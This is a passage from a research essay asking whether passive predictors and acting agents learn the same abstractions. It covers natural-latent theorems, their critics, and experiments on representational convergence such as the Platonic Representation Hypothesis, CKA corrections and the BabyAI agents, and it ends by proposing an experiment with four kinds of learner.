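All of Wentworth and Lorell's guarantees require the learners to agree on the distribution of observables. This is a mild assumption for two predictors, since both should approach the same distribution given enough data from the same source. It is a stronger assumption for an agent, because its data depend partly on how it acts. In the hidden-switch example, a passive learner expects the lights to match every time, while the agent finds that they match 75% of the time. An agent that sets the left light in only one case in ten finds that they match 95% of the time. All three agree about what happens when nobody sets a light, so the theorems apply to that case. But a passive learner that has never seen anybody set a light may have no settled prediction about what happens when somebody does, and without agreement the theorems don't apply there.

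Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but their theorem on translation assumes that the two agents' predictions match exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows why it is difficult to relax this assumption to near agreement. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and the other is nearly certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

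The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the average evidence that an observation from one gives against the other. Here it is about 50 bits in each direction, which is small relative to the system's two million bits. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty because that agent sees no connection to explain. Each latent meets both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Larger channels and smaller probabilities can make the mismatch arbitrarily extreme, so a small divergence does not in general imply similar natural latents.

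The example may be less worrying for two passive learners than it looks. Comparing a single input with its output would convince either agent of the other's view, so they could not keep disagreeing for long if they saw the same transmissions. But an agent that often overwrites the output without recording that it did so sees a weaker connection between input and output than a passive learner does, and more data of the same kind would not make the two agree.

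The post considers several repairs. One is to use a different measure of distance, since the two agents expect very different things. Another is to build the latent by redrawing each part of the data at random from its distribution given all the other parts. In the channel example, the latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but what the agents expect of the data given a value of the latent differs by only about 100 bits on average. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for this construction, which weakens as the number of parts grows. A third repair is to assume one true distribution and have both agents look for latents that are natural over it. This would suit two predictors better than a predictor and an agent, unless the true distribution also covered what happens under each action.

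In the comments, a reader suggests that the measure of distance should account for interventions, so that two models are close if they lead to similar policies. By that measure, Alice and Bob would disagree about the lights from the start, even though their predictions have zero divergence. The measure would suit agents better, but it would make agreement harder to reach, because a passive learner would first need the right causal model.

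### Senses and goals

A more general objection is that the abstractions a learner uses depend on the learner as much as on the world. Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. He thinks they would need similar senses, environments, physical constraints and goals. He suggests that if the hypothesis has to include all these conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems use identical abstractions.

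In his example for the senses, two systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first will have a concept of blue. Natural latents handle this case well, because the theorems cover only the observations that both systems make. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a colour photograph, but a black-and-white photograph doesn't contain it, so the second system lacks that abstraction and has no rival one.

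A reply in the comments on Harwood's post adds that capable systems can overcome the limits of their senses. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people had instruments to detect them. The more two systems' senses differ, the more capable the systems must be before we should expect them to converge.

However, instruments can change what they measure. A thermometer exchanges heat with its surroundings, which makes no difference to a bath but can noticeably cool or warm a drop of water. Observers with different instruments may therefore alter small systems in different ways and fail to agree on observables, even though none of them meant to intervene. People also choose which instruments to build and what to record with them, which is partly why two predictors trained on human photographs and text have the same observables.

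To illustrate how goals might shape concepts, Harwood imagines a game on a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. Each must play with a program too short to include a separate instruction for every pixel. Harwood expects the first player to form concepts of the top and bottom halves, and the second to form concepts of the edge and the middle.

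This is plausible, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. If the starting colours are independent of one another, no group of pixels carries information about the rest, and the only natural latent is an empty one. "Top half" is a useful category for one player's task, but nothing in the pixels distinguishes it from other groupings. The game shows that agents also use abstractions that are not natural latents, and that these can vary with their goals.

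The reply in the comments accepts that the environments must be mostly the same, but not that goals or constraints must be similar. It counts a failure to converge under different goals as one of the clearest ways the hypothesis could be false. It adds the condition that the goals must reward fairly general capabilities and the systems must achieve them. A game with 36 pixels doesn't reward general capabilities. The condition is reasonable, since a system that needs to do many things will need more of the available abstractions. But it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure to converge on a lack of generality. Harwood mentions a proposal that would be easier to check, that small changes to a system's goals change its abstractions only slightly and large changes in abstractions require vastly different goals. He knows of no work that develops it.

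In the gas example, physics and what a learner can measure limit the possible abstractions more than the learner's goals do. Knowing the pressure doesn't help someone who cares only about where one particular molecule is. But collisions make the molecule's path chaotic, so without extraordinarily precise measurements nobody can predict its position much later any better than the temperature, pressure and volume allow. Caring about the molecule doesn't create a better summary of the gas. A learner that could measure every molecule precisely enough would have a better one, but it would also have different observations.

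Goals still matter when comparing agents with predictors. Training typically rewards a predictor for representing anything that improves its predictions, while an agent may need to represent only what affects its success. If the two represent different things, the difference may come from their goals rather than from the interventions in the agent's data.

### Who chooses the parts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations into parts. This assumption matters because the natural latent can depend on the division. Suppose the two balls are always near the same end of the track, both left or both right, with small independent normal deviations of equal size. If the parts are the balls' positions, either position reveals which end they are at, so the parts share one bit of information and the end is a natural latent. If the parts are instead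 the midpoint and the distance between the balls, only the midpoint reveals the end. These two quantities are independent, so they share no information and the natural latent is empty.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the world has a preferred division into parts. Physical influences travel from each place to its neighbours, and a sensor responds to conditions at its own location, so the sensible parts are small regions of space and time. On this view, the midpoint between two distant balls is an artificial choice. The reply is fairly strong for cameras and other physical sensors, but weaker as a general principle, because physicists routinely describe systems by their centre of mass and the distances from it, and the two-armed robot with linked controls would have good reason to do the same.

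Even with the parts agreed, the hypothesis in its usual form is stronger than what the theorems prove. The reply to Harwood describes natural abstractions as a discrete set and predicts that agents will not be spread over a continuum of alternatives, but the theorems don't rule out a continuum. In the gas, temperature and density together carry the same information as temperature and a second quantity, density multiplied by any power of temperature, so there are infinitely many equivalent pairs. Something else has to explain why learners would settle on one of them. The explanation might be simplicity, shared architecture, human vocabulary, or the fact that people heat rigid containers and move pistons. The fourth premise is true of this stronger claim, so an agent's interventions could affect whether the claim holds.

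## Whether the representations of predictors and agents converge in practice

The theorems allow predictors and agents to represent the world differently, but only experiments can show whether they do. Most of the relevant experiments compare predictors with one another, and only a few recent ones include networks that choose actions.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same reality, which a good enough learner could recover from either.

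A network represents each input as a list of numbers. The lists from two networks can't be compared directly, because they can differ in length and numbers in the same position need not correspond. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network places close together. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. If three of those ten pictures have their captions among those ten captions, the picture's score is 0.3. The alignment between the two models is the average score over all pictures.

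Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations, because each must be good enough for all of the tasks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that models converge on a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data. A joint distribution describes associations, the lowest of Pearl's three levels, so even if the hypothesis is entirely true, it does not follow that predictors have an agent's causal model.

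*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the theory behind the prediction, which assumes that events and observations correspond one to one for every sensor. Events would then occur together at the same rates in every kind of data. But real sensors lose information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour. The identifiability theorems similarly require an invertible mixing function.

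### Chance, categories and architecture

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of network size. The problem mainly affects scores that compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). Two independent sets of noise with 4,096 dimensions each would have a CKA of about 0.8 on 1,024 inputs. Real networks' activity is less evenly spread than noise, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with the number of dimensions. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so the extra pairs raise the score further by chance.

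Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that they no longer match the pictures, and recomputing the score each time. They count only the part of the real score that is above nearly all the shuffled ones, rescaled so that the maximum is still 1. For example, if 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.4, a real score of 0.7 becomes (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

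Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on the overlap score because two unrelated networks of any size share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs.

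Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest picture to a car may be the only other vehicle. Between one vision model and one language model, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind did not show this drop. The overlap between vision and language also stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection.

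Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a car and its caption. In a large collection, the pictures nearest to it in the vision model show cars in the same pose, while the captions nearest to its caption in the language model describe the same make of car in any pose. Both models represent it as a car but organise cars differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap, and the gains from better language models levelled off for recent ones. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorems about natural latents, which guarantee agreement only on information that is in both the picture and the caption. Two learners can therefore differ in fine detail even when neither has intervened on anything.

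In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and checked some results on two larger models. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions of the same models with random weights.

Usama and Chang did not apply a correction like that of Gröger and colleagues, and 800 inputs are few for networks of this width, so chance may account for much of the CKA figures. But the overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01. So untrained language models do group inputs in similar ways. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' shared architecture and conclude that training makes their representations less similar.

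I don't think the second conclusion follows from the scores alone.

Untrained networks may group problems by length or shared words, while trained networks may group them by subject. The trained models could therefore have learned something in common even though the score is lower after training. But the result shows that a high score alone is not evidence of shared knowledge about the world, and that studies of alignment need untrained networks as a baseline.

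Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the first point where a classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If predictors differ this much from one another in their later layers, a similar difference between a predictor and an agent would not be evidence that acting caused it.

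### An agent that learned to follow instructions

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of language models with an agent. The agent moves around a small simulated room called BabyAI, which contains balls, boxes and keys in six colours. It sees the nearby part of the room and receives an instruction such as "pick up the blue key". Six action phrases, three kinds of object and six colours give 108 instructions.

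The agent learned from 10,000 demonstrations by a scripted bot that can carry out every instruction. At each step, the network received the instruction and the current image, and training adjusted it to choose the bot's action. One part of the network turned the instruction into a list of 128 numbers, which another part combined with the image to choose an action. The instruction part started with no knowledge of language, so whatever it learned about the words came from learning to act. Milano and Nolfi trained ten such networks, which succeeded in up to 95% of the tasks that involved moving away from an object and 85% of the others.

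They then gave the 108 instructions to language models and to two models trained on both pictures and text, CLIP and BLIP. They compared these with the agent using precision at k, the share of the k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. With k = 15, they report that the agent scored 0.70 to 0.73 with BLIP and with the language models that predict the next word (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek), though their table of averages gives 0.66 to 0.70. The language models scored 0.83 to 0.93 with one another. The agent scored only 0.31 with CLIP and 0.35 with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words.

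The 0.70 figure looks less impressive beside the results for smaller k. The next table gives the averages for Llama and for random vectors. The last column gives the calculated score for two models that agree on which 21 instructions are closest to each instruction but order those 21 at random.

| Neighbours compared | Agent and Llama | Agent and random vectors | Same 21 neighbours in random order |
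|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The last column fits the agent's scores closely, so the agent's and Llama's representations may match on broad groups of instructions but hardly at all within them. Each instruction shares its action phrase with 17 others, so a group of about this size could consist largely of instructions that begin with the same words. An untrained network might also place such instructions close together. Milano and Nolfi compared the agent with random vectors and shuffled sentences, but neither comparison tests this possibility.

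Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about intervening agents. Milano and Nolfi contrast the passive learning of language models with an agent that shapes its own experience, but the bot gathered all the agent's training data, so in this report's terms the agent was a passive learner with records of somebody else's actions. They also compared only the representations of instructions, which depend on the words and not on the room, so the comparison could not show whether the agent represents two balls by their positions or by their midpoint and distance.

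### Robot policies and predictors of the next state

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares models' representations with robots' movements. It uses episodes from datasets of robots handling objects. Each episode has an image, an instruction and the path that the robot's hand then followed. A model scores highly if episodes that are neighbours in its representation also have similar paths.

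Among 12 models that control robots, scores had a correlation of 0.72 with success on simulated tasks. Xie and colleagues also scored eight vision-language models before they were trained to control a robot. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the models' performance after that training, while their scores on questions about pictures had a correlation of −0.15. So some predictors already group scenes partly by the movements they require, and this seems to matter for control. The exact correlations are uncertain because they come from only 12 and eight models.

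This is evidence that passive training can produce features useful for acting. It doesn't compare predictors with agents, because the paths come from recordings rather than the model's own actions. It also doesn't show whether the model represents the causal variables separately. If scenes with a cup on the left always come with paths to the left, a representation of the whole scene can score well without separating the cup from the table.

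The predictors in Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, come closer to learning causal models. Each predicts the next state of a simulated environment from earlier states and the actions taken. The environments include a maze, an object-pushing task, and a rope. All the predictors had the same architecture but received their images through different vision networks, which stayed fixed during training.

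Predictors that used vision transformers became more alike over ten rounds of training in most of the environments. Li, Ma and colleagues checked that this similarity did not come only from the vision networks. Passing the images through a barely trained predictor usually lowered the similarity, and further training often raised it again. In several cases, they could also connect layers from two predictors through a small trained adapter and still plan successfully.

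The predictor that used a ResNet, an older type of vision network, did not converge with the others. It also planned less well, succeeding in 26% of the pushing tasks compared with 68% to 90% for the others, so the difference in its representations could reflect ability as well as architecture. All these predictors learned passively from data that included actions, so the experiment supports the view that passive learners with the same interventional data can converge. It doesn't test whether they converge with a learner that lacks such data.

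### The same model before and after acting

Comparing one language model before and after reinforcement learning in an interactive environment would avoid some of these problems, because the two versions share an architecture and pretraining data. Many current models go through both pretraining and this kind of reinforcement learning, so for them the predictor and the agent are the same model at different stages of training.

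Some existing studies make related comparisons. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) examines how training a model to track the state of its environment affects later reinforcement learning. The argument here concerns the reverse, how acting affects the representation. Xie and colleagues report that training a vision-language model to control a robot brings its features closer to the robot's movements, unless the vision network is kept fixed. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP became less aligned with language models after further training to classify images. Further training can therefore move a representation towards or away from that of other models, depending on the task, but neither of these two studies involves a learner that gathers its own data.

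Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained weights, so the two copies may be similar because that training changed little, and an agent trained from scratch might have learned something else. If the representation changes, the cause could be the reward rather than the interventions. A third copy, trained to predict the records of the second copy's actions and their results, would help separate these explanations. If it changed in the same way, neither acting nor the reward would be necessary for the change.

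### What alignment scores miss

The example of the two balls shows a more basic limit, which is that nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA do not change when a representation is rotated. Suppose one network represents the balls by their positions x₁ and x₂, and another by (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, which are the midpoint and the signed distance in suitable units. The second representation is a rotation of the first, so all distances are the same. For example, moving the balls from (0, 0) to (3, 1) changes the first representation by √(3² + 1²) = √10 and the second by √((4/√2)² + (−2/√2)²) = √10. The two networks would therefore score perfectly on both measures, although a push on one ball changes one variable in the first network and two in the second.

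A change of units can have the opposite effect. From the arrangement (0, 0), moving the first ball by 1 centimetre is a smaller change than moving the second by 2 centimetres. If a network records the first ball in millimetres and the second in centimetres, the changes become 10 and 2, so (0, 0) has a different nearest neighbour. This can lower an alignment score, even though the identifiability theorems treat the latents as the same. The score can also stay perfect when representations differ in the way that the argument depends on.

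In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between similar neighbourhoods and shared coordinates. They trained networks on artificial languages with the same high-level grammar but different words and low-level rules. Networks trained separately on two of these languages had similar neighbourhoods in their middle layers. Coordinates were shared, so that a readout trained on one language worked on the other, only when training included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Scores that ignore rotations cannot detect whether coordinates are shared.

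Adapters between networks don't solve the problem, because an adapter can learn to undo the rotation. Linear probes don't solve it either, because a probe that can read off two positions can also read off their sum and difference. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that two models that learn to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong represent the state of the game in an approximately linear form. Altering these representations confirmed that the models use them. That is better evidence of a working model than similarity would be, but it doesn't show which of several equivalent sets of variables the model uses.

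Differences in causal direction are even harder to detect. Two networks may represent A and B with the same numbers but differ in which one they model as the cause. Comparing their representations of unaltered data would show no difference.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue more generally against relying on alignment. Philosophers have long pointed out that a state that reliably occurs when dogs are present may also occur when somebody sees a horse in poor light, so correlation alone cannot establish that the state represents dogs. Landau and Keren argue that we must also examine how the rest of the system uses the state to carry out tasks. For causal abstractions, the relevant use is predicting what happens after an intervention.

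### A test that could tell

A better experiment would score learners on those predictions. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) offers a precedent. In its benchmark, a learner can explore 43 small grid worlds and then answers questions about how each one works. The learner may represent the worlds in any way. To test the argument about agents, researchers would also need passive learners with matched data.

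They could use a simulated track with two balls, so that they know the true variables and can alter any of them. Four learners with the same architecture would each see the same number of images and learn to predict the next one:

- The acting learner chooses pushes and sees the results.
- The informed spectator receives the acting learner's images and a record of every push.
- The uninformed spectator receives the same images without the record.
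- The observer receives images of the balls moving when nobody pushes them.

The researchers would then introduce interventions that none of the learners had seen, such as a magnet that holds one ball still. Since a learner cannot know in advance what the magnet does, each would get a few examples and then predict the results in new situations. A learner that represents the balls separately has to learn a change to only one variable, while a learner that uses the midpoint and the distance has to learn a change to both and would probably need more examples. The number of examples a learner needs is therefore some evidence of which variables it uses. The researchers would also test a rigid bar that fixes the distance between the balls, which would favour the learner that uses the midpoint and the distance, so that the test as a whole does not favour one choice of variables.

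| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The observer does as well as the acting learner on every intervention | Passive observation and the learners' shared biases are enough |
| The acting learner and the informed spectator do equally well, and the observer does worse | Interventional data matter, but producing them does not |
| The informed spectator does better than the uninformed one | The record of actions matters |
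| The acting learner does better than the informed spectator | Acting itself helps, as it did in the paired Atari experiments |
| The observer does better with the bar and the acting learner with the magnet | The two use different variables |

The last result would be the clearest evidence against convergence, because it would show that the representations differ in kind and not just in accuracy. Each type of learner would need many runs with different initial weights, because two observers may differ from each other as much as an observer differs from an agent. Only a larger difference between the types than within them would support the argument. Training a second agent with linked controls for the midpoint and the distance would show whether the available actions determine the variables it learns.

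The same design could work for language models if the researchers started from several copies of one pretrained model and described the system in text. They would have to describe it using sensor readings that mix the underlying variables, because ordinary words such as "the red ball" would reveal the variables to the models.
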